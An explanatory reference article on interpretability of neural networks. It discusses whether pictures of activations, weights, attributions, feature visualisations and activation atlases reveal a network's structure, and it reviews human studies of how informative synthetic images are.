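# Do pictures of a neural network show its structure or only its activations?

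## What can a picture of a neural network be a picture of?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure adjusts the millions or billions of numbers used in that arithmetic until the outputs are right on a large set of examples, instead of a person choosing them by hand. The trained network works, but it comes with no explanation of how. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to provide one, and they rely heavily on pictures. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) surveys such pictures and lists what they show: the network's architecture, its learned weights and filters, the activations of its parts, gradients, clouds of points in high-dimensional space, and summary statistics such as accuracy over time.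 These are different kinds of object, and a reader who mistakes a picture of one for a picture of another can form a false belief about the network.

### Units, weights and features

A unit is an element of a network that produces one number. It multiplies each number it receives from units in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. The resulting number is the unit's activation for a given input. An active unit excites a unit in the next layer if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020, *Zoom In*). After training, the weights are fixed, but the activations depend on the input.

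Image networks run the same arithmetic at every position in the image. A filter has a small grid of weights for each incoming channel. It slides over the previous layer's output and produces a map of responses. The filter and its map together make up a channel. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes the activations of one such layer as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and the third for the channel. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* notes that some researchers use "neuron" for a whole channel and others only for one position within it. The word "unit" avoids this disagreement, and for an image network it usually means the whole channel.

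A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Sometimes a single unit represents a feature. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, some channels respond to curved edges, each at a particular orientation. Other features correspond to directions, which are weighted combinations of the units in a layer.

Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. One channel in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle common property behind the three. Polysemantic units complicate drawing the connections in a network. If a unit that responds to five features feeds another that responds to five, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

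Their explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, so the features overlap. In their example, one InceptionV1 layer has a clean car channel, with positive weights from wheels at the bottom of its input window and from car windows at the top. The next layer has no such channel, and the car feature is spread over several channels that mostly respond to dogs. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles, so a layer can store many more features if they overlap. The overlap causes little confusion as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture.

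Two tools are designed to undo the overlap. One is the sparse autoencoder, a model that learns to represent a layer's activations using a few active features from a large set, and to rebuild the activations from those features. It gives a new description of the layer's activations but doesn't show how the network computed them.

A transcoder learns to predict a layer's output from its input through a few active features, and it stands in for the layer's computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) tested transcoders on language models in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A transcoder usually has far more features than the layer's input has dimensions. Those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features each.

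A useful picture of a language model may not have to start from one of these tools, because the model's plain units can also work. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how few parts of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, one must keep to preserve its preference for the right verb form ("The parents *are*", "The parent *is*"). About 200 plain units were nearly enough, which is comparable to what sparse-autoencoder features achieve. This was partly because they used activations inside each block rather than the block's output, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also point out that learned features only approximate the original model and leave an unexplained error. A picture of such features therefore shows an approximation of the model, and someone has to check how accurate it is.

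### Activations, weights and attributions

Most of the relevant pictures show activations, weights, attributions, or a mixture of these. Activations change with the input. Weights are part of the network and can be read without an input. Attributions are estimates of how much one part contributed to another part, or to the output, on a particular input, and they depend on both the input and the weights.

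Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, compare understanding a network to reverse-engineering a compiled program. In their analogy, the weights are the machine instructions, and the units are roughly the registers that hold the program's values as it runs. A log of register values from a thousand runs is useful, but it doesn't contain the program. Voss and colleagues found it odd that researchers seldom looked at weights. The usual exception was the first layer of an image network, whose weights connect directly to the red, green and blue input values and so look like small images. A weight between hidden layers connects two unlabelled quantities, so a diagram needs some way to label both.

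Attributions are the easiest of the three to misread. In computer vision they usually appear as heat maps, which *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes as importance scores laid over the image to show which parts mattered. In language models they often appear as arrows between features, which look like wiring. Suppose, to use an example from Dunefsky and colleagues, that a test on one sentence shows that a feature for Polish surnames was important in activating some later feature. That test can't establish whether an English surname would have done just as well, or whether there are other sentences in which the Polish-surname feature is active and the later feature is inactive.

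Their remedy is to split the attribution into two factors. With transcoders in place of the layers, the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same word is

contribution = (activation of the earlier feature) × (**d** · **e**),

where **d** is the vector that the earlier feature adds to the model's running state when it is active, and **e** is the vector that determines how strongly the later feature responds to that state. The activation depends on the input. The product **d** · **e** does not, since it comes from the trained weights alone. In the ordinary method, which takes a gradient through the original layer, the second factor also shifts with the input, so the score cannot be separated into a fixed connection and a momentary activity.

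*Circuit Insights* (2025) compares the two kinds of picture for one feature of the language model Gemma 2 2B that responds to variants of the word "all". The input-based graph for the prompt "The team completed all" contains edges that depend on the preceding words, which the graph built from weights lacks. Two strong connections from earlier layers appear in both graphs. So the pictures can agree, at least in part, but researchers need to check each connection.

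A diagram labelled "circuit" could show either of two things, because researchers use the word in two reasonable ways. Olah and colleagues (2020) define a circuit as a set of features together with the weights between them in the original network. Arora and colleagues (2026) use edges to represent causal influence on a task, and both the nodes and the edges may depend on the input.

### Two networks with the same activations

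A very small example shows how far the three can come apart. Take two networks, each with inputs a and b that can be 0 or 1, and a single output unit y:

- Network 1 computes y = ReLU(2a − 3b).
- Network 2 computes y = ReLU(2a).

Suppose that a and b are never both 1 in the data.

| a | b | In the data? | Network 1: sum before ReLU | Network 1: y | Network 2: sum before ReLU | Network 2: y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
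| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | no | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The two networks have identical activations on all the data, so any display made only from those activations will also be identical, whether it is a bar chart, a heat map of y or a gallery of the inputs on which y is highest. Yet the input b inhibits y with strength 3 in network 1 and has no connection to y in network 2. The outputs differ only at a = b = 1, where network 1 gives 0 and network 2 gives 2.

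Within the data, the difference appears only in the sum of −3 in the third row, which the ReLU discards. Someone who recorded sums before the ReLU would see it. Such a number may not matter to the network's computation, though, because the ReLU removes any information about how far below zero a sum lies. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) raises this question about images chosen to make a unit's sum as negative as possible.

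Gradients do better because they can expose the connection, but only at inputs where the ReLU in network 1 is on. The gradient of y with respect to b is the rate at which y changes when b changes slightly. At a = 0, b = 1, the ReLU is off, so a small change in b leaves y at zero and the gradient is 0, as in network 2. At a = 1, b = 0, the ReLU is on and the gradient is −3, compared with 0 in network 2. But a common attribution score multiplies the gradient by the input's value. Since b is 0 at that point, its score is 0 × −3 = 0. This score for b is zero in both networks on every example in the data.

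The score fails even on inputs where the connection affects the output. At a = b = 1 in network 1, deleting b would raise the output from 0 to 2, so b has a large effect. But the ReLU is off there, so the gradient is zero and b again gets a score of zero. The integrated gradients method avoids this by averaging the gradient as b moves from 0 to 1. With a held at 1, the gradient is −3 until b reaches 2/3 and zero from then on, so the average is −3 × 2/3 = −2, which is the effect of b. However, integrated gradients also gives b a score of zero on the three examples in the data if it starts from b = 0.

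Flat spots of this kind occur in large models too. Attention, the part of a language model that moves information between words, uses a function called softmax to turn scores into shares that add up to one. When one share is close to one, the softmax is saturated, and small changes to the scores barely change the shares. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which itself draws graphs from gradient attributions, warns that gradients through a saturated softmax tend to underestimate the effect of removing an earlier part of the model.

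### A working test

The example suggests that a display represents structure if changing a connection would change the display even when the activations shown stay the same. This test is this reference's own and not an established standard.

If we replace the −3 in network 1 with 0, a chart of activations on the data does not change, so it does not represent that connection. A drawing of the weights loses an edge, so it does represent it. Whether an attribution display represents a given connection depends on the formula and the input. The raw gradient changes from −3 to 0 at a = 1, b = 0, but it does not change at a = 0, b = 1, and gradient times input does not change on any of the three examples. Readers therefore have to ask how an attribution display was made before they interpret its arrows.

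A display that fails the test can still be useful, because activations are often good evidence about the connections that produce them. Passing is also a matter of degree, since a drawing can represent some facts about the connections and omit others. A well-known example from neuroscience is the connectome, a map of which neurons in a brain connect to which. Voss and colleagues observe that it shows only which weights are non-zero. It leaves out whether a connection excites or inhibits, and how strongly. A connectome would distinguish network 1 from network 2, because b has an edge in only one of them, but it would not distinguish network 1 from a network that computes ReLU(2a + 3b), in which b drives the output up to 3 instead of holding it down. People who study artificial networks can read the signs and sizes of the weights directly from the network's file.

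From a correct drawing of the weights, one can also predict what the network will do on inputs that nobody has tried. Olah and colleagues hold their own work to the standard that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change after an edit to the weights. One can predict from the formula for network 1, but not from any record of activations on the data, that deleting the −3 will raise the output at a = b = 1 from 0 to 2.

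The −3 is a real part of network 1, but it never affects the outputs on the data. Any zero or negative weight on b gives the same outputs on all three examples, so training doesn't particularly favour −3 over −0.1 or −300 unless it also penalises large weights. If the weight were −300, a diagram that draws thicker lines for larger weights would make it the most prominent feature, although removing it would change nothing the network has ever done on its data. Trained networks can also contain large weights with no useful role, and overlapping features are one source of them. Whether the −3 belongs in an explanation of network 1 depends on what the explanation is for. It can be left out of an explanation of the network's behaviour on its data, but it is the most important thing to know about b when explaining behaviour after release, when somebody may well feed the network a = b = 1.

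## What do displays of activations show, and what do they leave out?

A middle layer of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) produces tens of thousands of activations for a single photograph, because each of its hundreds of channels responds at every position. That is too many numbers for anyone to read, so every display of activations leaves most of them out. Some displays show one channel's response to one image, some show a few of the most extreme activations from a large data set, and others show averages. Readers need to know which method a display uses before drawing conclusions from it.

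### One channel at a time

The simplest display is the activation map, which shows one channel's response to an image by colouring each position according to the channel's activation there. In most layers the map is much coarser than the image, so software enlarges it before overlaying it. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) fills in the missing values by interpolation, then keeps only the places where the activation exceeds a threshold, set so that the channel passes it at 0.5% of all positions in the data set. The channel supplies only a few values, so the smooth outline around a dog's head in such a picture comes from the interpolation. Each value is also computed from a window of the image wider than the spot it colours.

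An activation map shows where a channel is active, but not whether that activity affected the network's answer. If someone cut every connection leading out of the channel, it could no longer affect the answer, but its activation map would not change. People often misread activation maps as showing what mattered to the answer, since attribution heat maps look the same. The interface in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* shows activation and contribution separately. Hovering over a channel brings up its activation map, while a legend lists the channel's estimated contribution to each class.

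To describe a channel over more than one image, researchers run the network on a large data set and show the few images or patches on which the channel was most active. These examples are real inputs and easy to collect, but they come only from the top of the channel's range, so they don't fully define what it detects. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes a mixture of channels whose strongest images made it look like a consistent head detector, but which scored worse on heads over the whole data set.

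That score compares M, the region of an image where the channel exceeds its threshold, with L, the region that human annotators have labelled with a concept such as "head". It is the total area where M and L overlap divided by the total area that either covers, with both totals taken over the whole data set. Bau and colleagues computed it for 1,197 concepts and gave each channel its best-scoring label. They then showed people fifteen images per channel with the active patches highlighted. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for the channels they considered interpretable, against 91% of the labels that people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Some of the gap comes from differences in vocabulary, as with one channel that people had labelled "horizontal lines" and the method labelled "crosswalk".

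Scoring a channel over the whole data set corrects for looking only at its strongest examples, but it doesn't separate causes from correlations. If the dogs in a data set usually stand on grass, a channel that responds only to grass will have dogs in its strongest examples and will also overlap somewhat with dogs across the whole set. One way to find out what causes the response is to build an input that contains only what is needed to activate the channel.

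### Images made by gradient ascent

Feature visualisation does this by treating the image itself as the thing to adjust. Let f(x) be the activation of the chosen unit on image x. The aim is to find

x* = arg max f(x),

the image on which the unit is most active. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so one starts from random noise and repeatedly applies

x ← x + η · ∂f/∂x,

where ∂f/∂x is the gradient of the activation with respect to every pixel and η is a small step size. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, point out that this closely resembles ordinary training, except that the weights stay frozen while the input changes. The procedure finds a local maximum, which may not be the highest one.

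One has to choose f. The neuron objective uses a channel's activation at one position. The channel objective combines its activations at all positions, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) used it for most of the images in *Feature Visualization*. Repeating a pattern across the image raises the channel objective, so a picture tiled with eyes doesn't mean that the channel detects crowds of eyes. For an output class, one can maximise either the class's raw score or its probability after the softmax. The probability can also rise because rival classes' scores fall. Olah and colleagues found that maximising raw scores gave better-looking images.

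The two small networks from the previous section, y = ReLU(2a − 3b) and y = ReLU(2a), show what this procedure can detect. Now a and b can take any value from 0 to 1, and the ascent starts at a = 0.6, b = 0.2 with η = 0.1. In network 1, the gradient is 2 for a and −3 for b, so after one step a is 0.8 and b has reached its minimum of 0. After a second step, a is 1. In network 2, a also reaches 1 in two steps, but b stays at 0.2 because its gradient is zero. Both networks finish with y = 2.

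So the ascent responds to the −3, which has no effect on the recorded activations. By the previous section's test, feature visualisation does represent something about the connections, but one optimised input isn't enough to determine what. A final value of b = 0 could mean that b inhibits the unit, or just that b started at 0. Telling these apart requires repeating the ascent from several starting points, and some of those fail. At a = b = 0.5, the sum in network 1 is −0.5, so the ReLU is off, the gradient is zero and the ascent can't change the input.

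Adding more starting points also won't reveal which hidden channels a network uses, because the gradient depends only on the overall function from pixels to unit. A network that computed the same function through completely different hidden channels would produce exactly the same images. A picture of a dog's head with visible eyes and fur is therefore not evidence that an eye channel and a fur channel feed the unit. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also acknowledges that feature visualisation helps show what a network detects but leaves open how it assembles the pieces.

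### Why the pictures need help to look like anything

In a real image network, the plain update rule produces an image full of fine, meaningless noise that activates the unit very strongly. *Feature Visualization* says that nobody fully understands why, but partly attributes the noise to layers that skip positions or pool them together, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. The noise is closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a network misclassifies them. *Learned Features* notes that generating either kind of image involves maximising a unit's activation, and that one difference is the starting image.

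Researchers therefore add a regulariser, which is some extra pressure towards images that look natural. Most of them fall into three families:

- Frequency penalties punish differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at each step. The objective becomes f(x) − λR(x), where R measures the roughness of the image and λ sets how much it counts. This also suppresses real edges.
- Transformation robustness shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive such changes can grow. *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 steps with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and changes of scale of up to 5%.
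- Learned priors restrict the search to images that a second, generative network can produce. These give the most photographic results, but it may be unclear which parts came from the unit and which from the generator.

Another common technique is to adjust the strengths of the waves that make up the image (its Fourier components) instead of the pixels. The set of possible images stays the same, but the ascent takes a different path through it, and fine patterns grow more slowly. Zhu and Cangelosi used this technique on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the technique only speeds up the search or also changes which maximum it finds.

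The finished picture therefore depends on both the unit and the regulariser. A natural look is weak evidence that the unit prefers natural things, because the regulariser rewards that look. Stronger regularisation also reintroduces correlations, and in the extreme case one is again choosing among real photographs.

Even a good picture shows only one maximum of a channel's activation. For one InceptionV1 channel, plain optimisation produced an image with two eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then optimised several images together, adding a term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves. All the new images shared a fur-like texture, and the dataset examples that activated the channel most strongly included a spoon with similar colour and texture. A reader who saw only the first image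 would have misunderstood the channel. For another channel, the same technique produced cats, foxes and cars. However, rewarding differences can also introduce unrelated details, including eyes. Experimenters have directly tested the separate question of whether such images show how a channel responds to ordinary photographs.

### Tables of units against inputs

Synthesised images suit vision networks, but networks that read text need a different kind of display. *ACTIVIS* describes a tool that Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) built with engineers at Facebook. The tool centres on a table with one row per input and one column per unit, where darker cells mean stronger activations. A row can also stand for a subset of inputs, such as all questions that begin with "What is".

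In one illustrative scenario, an analyst examines a network that sorts questions into six classes. The network misclassifies many questions with numerical answers, such as "What is the diameter of a golf ball?", as requests for a description. The analyst adds a row to the display for all "What is" questions, sees no pattern in it, and concludes that the network may not have learned to tell different kinds of "What is" questions apart.

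That might be right, but any row that summarises many inputs can hide a pattern. Suppose the summary is an average, unit A has activation 10 on numerical questions and 0 on the rest, and unit B does the opposite. If half the questions in the subset are numerical, both cells show 5. The row looks uniform even though the two units separate the questions perfectly. To rule this out, one has to split the subset by its correct answers and compare the rows.

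The units in the table all belong to one layer, and in an ordinary feed-forward layer there are no connections between them. So when two columns are dark in the same rows, neither unit is driving the other, though readers could easily think so. The units can be active together because they have similar weights from the layer below, or because the things they respond to tend to occur together. Kahng and colleagues draw the network's architecture in a separate panel, as a graph of operations that shows which layer feeds which but leaves out the individual weights.

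### Grids and groups

Channels seldom act alone, so some displays combine them. At each position in an image, a layer's activations form a vector with one number per channel. One can optimise an image to produce that vector instead of a single channel's activation. An activation grid does this at every position and arranges the resulting images to match the layout of the original photograph, so one cell might show something like a floppy ear and another a patch of grass.

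Each cell is a synthesised image that tends to evoke activations similar to the photograph's. It is therefore misleading to think of the cells as a blurry copy of the photograph as the network "sees" it, although they look like one. The synthesis targets the direction of the activation vector and discards its length, so a faint response looks as vivid as a strong one. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* therefore scales each cell according to the length of its vector.

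A grid still has hundreds of cells, and each mixes everything the layer detects at that position. Neuron groups reduce this to a handful of items. The layer's activations on one image form a matrix A, with a row per position and a column per channel, which is approximated as the product of two smaller matrices with no negative entries, A ≈ W × H. Each column of W gives where in the image a group is active, and the matching row of H gives which channels make up the group and in what proportions. The constraint against negative entries suits ReLU activations, which are never negative.

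A neuron group summarises which channels were active in the same places on one image, so another image needs a new set of groups. Despite the name, a neuron group is not a component of the network. Factorising the attributions instead of the activations gives different groups, which emphasise what caused the output, but both pictures would have the same label.

### The activation atlas

An activation atlas extends this from one image to a million. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter and colleagues ran a million training images through InceptionV1 and kept the activation vector at one random position in each. They used the UMAP algorithm to place the vectors on a plane, with similar vectors close together. Then they divided the plane into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell and synthesised an image for each average. The resulting atlas has a region of animal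 heads, a region of fruit, and sand that shades into water.

Averaging makes the map readable, but the average might not resemble any activation that the network has ever produced. If half of the vectors in a cell are (10, 0) and half are (0, 10), their average is (5, 5), and the icon would depict a blend of the two. Smaller cells reduce this problem but produce more icons to look at, and Carter and colleagues warn that the wrong cell size can hide important features. Each cell is also labeled with the class that its vectors support most, based on an attribution averaged over many different images. In early layers, these labels are fairly arbitrary.

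The atlas also omits how activations combine. The vectors are mixtures of a few hundred channels, and most possible mixtures never appear in a sample, so the map doesn't help readers think about new combinations. Readers also can't follow a feature from one layer's atlas to the next, because each layout is computed separately and similar icons appear in unrelated positions in different layers.

The atlas can still help predict the network's behaviour. When the researchers compared the activations that support "grey whale" with those that support "great white shark", they noticed an icon that resembled both the stitching on a baseball and a shark's teeth and gums. They pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network changed its answer to great white shark. They then tested ten such patches on 1,000 images each, with patches of random noise as a control, and the patches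 produced the intended wrong answer about two times in five. This is good evidence that the icon reflected something real about the network. That evidence came from attribution scores, which linked the icon to the shark class, and from changing the input to confirm the link, rather than from the icon's position in the atlas.

### What nearness means on a map

UMAP and an older method, t-SNE, both try to keep neighbours together. For each point, t-SNE converts distances in the original space into similarities, using a bell curve whose width it adjusts until the point has roughly a preset number of neighbours. It places all the points on a plane, measures their similarities there with a curve that has longer tails, and moves the points to reduce

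Σ p·log(p/q),

where p is the original similarity of a pair and q its similarity on the plane. This sum penalises neighbours that end up far apart much more than strangers that end up close together. UMAP builds a network of nearest neighbours, pulls linked points together and pushes random other pairs apart. In both cases, the user sets the number of neighbours, and the layout can change considerably with it.

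The size of a cluster on a t-SNE map carries little information. The method widens its curve for points in sparse regions, so a tight cluster and a loose one can come out the same size. The gap between two distant clusters is also unreliable, because t-SNE puts little weight on pairs of points that were never neighbours.

Some distortion is unavoidable whatever method is used to draw a flat map of activations. If 512 vectors each have a different channel at 1 and all the others at 0, every pair is exactly √2 apart. At most three points on a plane can all be the same distance from one another, so any flat map of these vectors must draw some pairs closer together than others. Carter and colleagues trace a path across a map from a single piece of fruit to many, but they caution that a smooth path on the plane may not correspond to a smooth path in the original space. In the *ACTIVIS* scenario,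 the table of activations made the six classes look distinct, while a two-dimensional projection of the same layer showed them partly mixed. An analyst who saw only one of these displays could have judged the classes to be more distinct or more mixed than they were.

Researchers draw the same sort of map for the features of a sparse autoencoder. Each point is usually a feature instead of an input, and its coordinates come from the vector **d** that the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Features for related topics often have similar vectors and form clusters that look like parts of a brain. But features from one sparse autoencoder aren't connected to each other, because they all describe the same layer's activations at the same moment.

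Nearness is no better a guide to connections when the features come from different layers. The direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one depends on **d** · **e**, the match between what the first adds and what the second responds to. A map compares the **d** of one feature with the **d** of another. Consider three features with two-dimensional vectors:

| Feature | Layer | Adds (**d**) | Responds to (**e**) |
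|---|---|---|---|
| A | earlier | (1, 0) | not needed here |
| B | later | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| C | later | (1, 0.1) | (0, 1) |

A map based on **d** puts A right next to C and far from B, even though A excites B with strength 1 and has no direct effect on C. Nearness on such a map means that two features write similar things, but the map doesn't show what reads them. Some maps use a different measure, such as how often two features are active together, so readers have to check which measure a map uses. It is also uncertain whether such features reflect the network or the data that went through it.

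### Is the channel the right unit?

Much of this assumes that a channel, or a feature that replaces it, is a sensible thing to draw. A layer's activations are a point in a space with one axis per channel, but one could describe the same point using other axes. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) objects to explaining networks neuron by neuron because neurons can be polysemantic and several fire together to represent a concept. An earlier study by Szegedy and colleagues found no difference in interpretability between individual units and random combinations of units.

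Bau and colleagues tested whether a layer's channels are more meaningful than random directions by rotating its axes. Suppose a layer has one channel for cats and one for cars. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates (cat + car)/√2 and (car − cat)/√2, each of which mixes the two. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can turn the axes back. In symbols, if the network is g(f(x)) and Q is the rotation, then setting r = Qf(x) and computing g(Qᵀr) gives exactly the same outputs. If the channels were no more meaningful than random directions, the rotated coordinates should match about as many concepts as the originals.

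Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. The number of distinct concepts with a matching coordinate fell by 80%, and partial rotations gave smaller drops. They repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on two other data sets and found a drop in both. The rotated activations were about as useful for learning as the originals. When they retrained the upper layers from scratch, accuracy reached 51.7% with rotation and 51.9% without.

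So the channel axes are special, at least in this network. One likely reason is that the ReLU acts on each channel separately, which singles out those axes. *Feature Visualization* reached a milder conclusion, that random directions often seem interpretable but less often than single channels do.

This does not rule out polysemantic channels, which the experiment had no way of counting. Each channel received only its best-scoring label, so a channel for cats and cars would count as one successful detector. The threshold for success was also low, at a score of 0.04. If the channel and the concept each cover 100 pixels, an overlap of 8 pixels is enough to exceed it (8/192 ≈ 0.042). Many channels scored far higher, and the researchers report that the ranking of networks did not depend on the threshold. Still, the detectors that Zhou and colleagues picture include one that responds to both horses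 and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets.

The more important limitation is that the rotation experiment compares channels only with random directions. A random direction in a space of 256 channels mixes nearly all of them, so this is a weak test, and channels could pass it without being the most interpretable directions. If the network uses superposition, some other directions should be better, and sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find them. Zhou and colleagues also found that widening the layer from 256 to 768 channels produced many more distinct detectors while accuracy hardly changed, as one would expect if concepts had been sharing channels in the narrower layer. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 channels added few new detectors, which they suggest could reflect a limit either of AlexNet or of the number of concepts useful for the task.

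### Visualising features instead of channels

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, compared raw channels with sparse-autoencoder features from the same layer by running gradient ascent on both. Their network was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it over many time-steps. A feature can play different roles at different time-steps, so they first measured how often each feature was among the 20 most active at each time-step across the training images. They then ran a separate optimisation at up to three of the time-steps where that frequency peaked.

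The synthesised image for raw channel 25 showed a jumble of eyes, noses, paws and feathers, and the channel's strongest dataset examples were a mix of dogs, cats and bears. The synthesised image for feature 9984 of the sparse autoencoder showed strokes running from top left to bottom right at every peak. The feature's dataset examples shared a diagonal composition but no object or texture, and a viewer could easily miss the composition without the synthesised image.

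The contrast is striking, but it rests on the researchers' visual judgement of selected examples from one layer of one model. They attribute any difference to the sparse autoencoder, but they tuned the regularisers separately for the two cases and ended up with different settings. Regularisation can change what a picture seems to depict. One feature's picture changed from a muddy, crowd-like texture to clear cables when they strengthened the random shifts and rotations. They also had to start each ascent from an image the model had generated with the feature boosted, because starting from noise produced only noise.

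The optimised images also produce activations well above the normal range. Feature 9984 reached 10.6, compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in ordinary use, and raw channel 25 reached 14.3, compared with a usual 3 to 5. High activation didn't make a picture meaningful, since the channel's image was jumbled despite its higher activation.

The ascent drove feature 10331, which produced human figures at two of its three peaks, to 6.7 at time-step 621, 3.4 at time-step 381 and 1.8 at time-step 121. But time-step 621 was the peak at which the feature was least often among the 20 most active. How often a feature is active depends on the images people feed in and on competition from other features, whereas how strongly it can be driven depends on the weights and on how well the search works. An analyst who had visualised only the time-step where the feature was most often active would have missed its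 strongest response.

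## Does a channel's image show what the channel responds to?

The optimised image for feature 9984 of Stable Diffusion drove the feature to about three times its usual maximum. An image that activates a unit so far beyond its normal range might be a poor guide to how the unit responds to ordinary inputs, even if the optimisation worked perfectly. Researchers have studied this by asking people to make predictions from such images, comparing how a network processes synthetic images and photographs, and proving what can be inferred about the rest of a function from its highest point.

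### Asking people to predict activations

Someone who has seen what a channel responds to should be able to predict its response to a new photograph. Borowski and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants studied synthetic images that activated a channel very strongly or very weakly. They then saw two new photographs, one that activated the channel extremely strongly and one that barely activated it, and chose the one they thought activated it more. They were correct 82% of the time (±4 points), compared with 50% for guessing, so the synthetic images contain useful information about the channel.

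Participants were more accurate, faster and more confident when they studied photographs that strongly activated the channel instead of synthetic images. Photographs led to higher accuracy in most layers, for both experts and lay people, and whether the visualisations were picked by hand or at random. When participants had only one reference image to study, their accuracy with synthetic images fell to 65%, again lower than with photographs.

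However, the task may favour photographs because they can lead participants to the right choice without showing them what the channel responds to. In the earlier example, a channel responds only to grass but has dogs in its strongest examples. A participant who wrongly decides that it detects dogs will still choose correctly whenever the new photograph also shows a dog on grass. The task therefore does little to measure the supposed advantage of synthetic images, which is that they separate causes from correlations.

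Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested the claim about causes more directly. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel in InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered in a flat colour. In one copy they placed the square where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more. Someone who thinks the grass channel detects dogs would tend to get this wrong, because they would expect covering the dog to lower the activation.

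Each participant saw nine reference images of one kind, or none. Each group had 50 crowdworkers, and two of the researchers also did every trial as experts.

| Reference images | Crowdworkers correct | Experts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four synthetic images | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66% | 70% |
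| None | 60% | 62% |

The margins are 3 to 5 points, and the paper's abstract gives 68% instead of 67% for synthetic images. Synthetic images therefore helped a little, but there is no sign that they helped more than photographs did. The photographs' advantage in the earlier task disappeared for the crowdworkers, which fits the suspicion that some of it came from correlations.

Simple rules did nearly as well as people who were shown pictures. Always choosing the copy that hid less of the main object was right 63% of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose square covered the less varied patch. Participants who saw synthetic images also agreed with each other less than those who saw photographs, averaging 0.14 compared with 0.33 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

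These scores are low partly because the task is hard. A square of fixed size can't neatly cover an eye or a curved edge, and accuracy tended to be higher when the two copies differed more in activation. Accuracy also varied a lot between channels. People did well on one that apparently responds to yellow and black, but were close to chance on many others. Every group had the same trials, though, so it is fairer to compare the kinds of display with each other than to judge them by their absolute scores.

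### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

Larger networks might be easier to read, because a network with more units might rely less on superposition and so have cleaner individual channels. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this on 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. Participants again chose which of two photographs activated a unit more strongly.

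Participants were right about 80% of the time for every network when the references were photographs. Neither a network's size nor the amount of its training data made much difference, and participants did slightly worse on the newest networks than on InceptionV1. Synthetic images helped less than photographs in every network tested with both. The researchers did not make synthetic images for the two vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted way to do so.

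The recipe for synthetic images may have disadvantaged the other networks, because people had mostly tuned it on InceptionV1. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network but kept most of the other choices. One network trained to resist adversarial changes to its inputs gave much better results with synthetic images than the ordinary version did. This suggests that noise in the optimisation is part of the problem, although photographs still gave clearly better results for that network.

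A small change to the test affected accuracy much more than any change of network. In the main experiment, the two photographs to choose between were the most extreme in the data set. For two of the networks, the researchers replaced them with less extreme ones, such as photographs at the 99th percentile of a channel's activation, but kept the same reference images. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell close to 50% when they were synthetic images.

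The activations formed a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate group at the top. There is therefore little support for the objection that less extreme photographs activate a channel for a separate reason, and so shouldn't be expected to have the same references explain them. The result is a serious problem for describing a channel's everyday behaviour, since 99% of photographs fall below the 99th percentile of activation.

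### Does the network process the image like a photograph?

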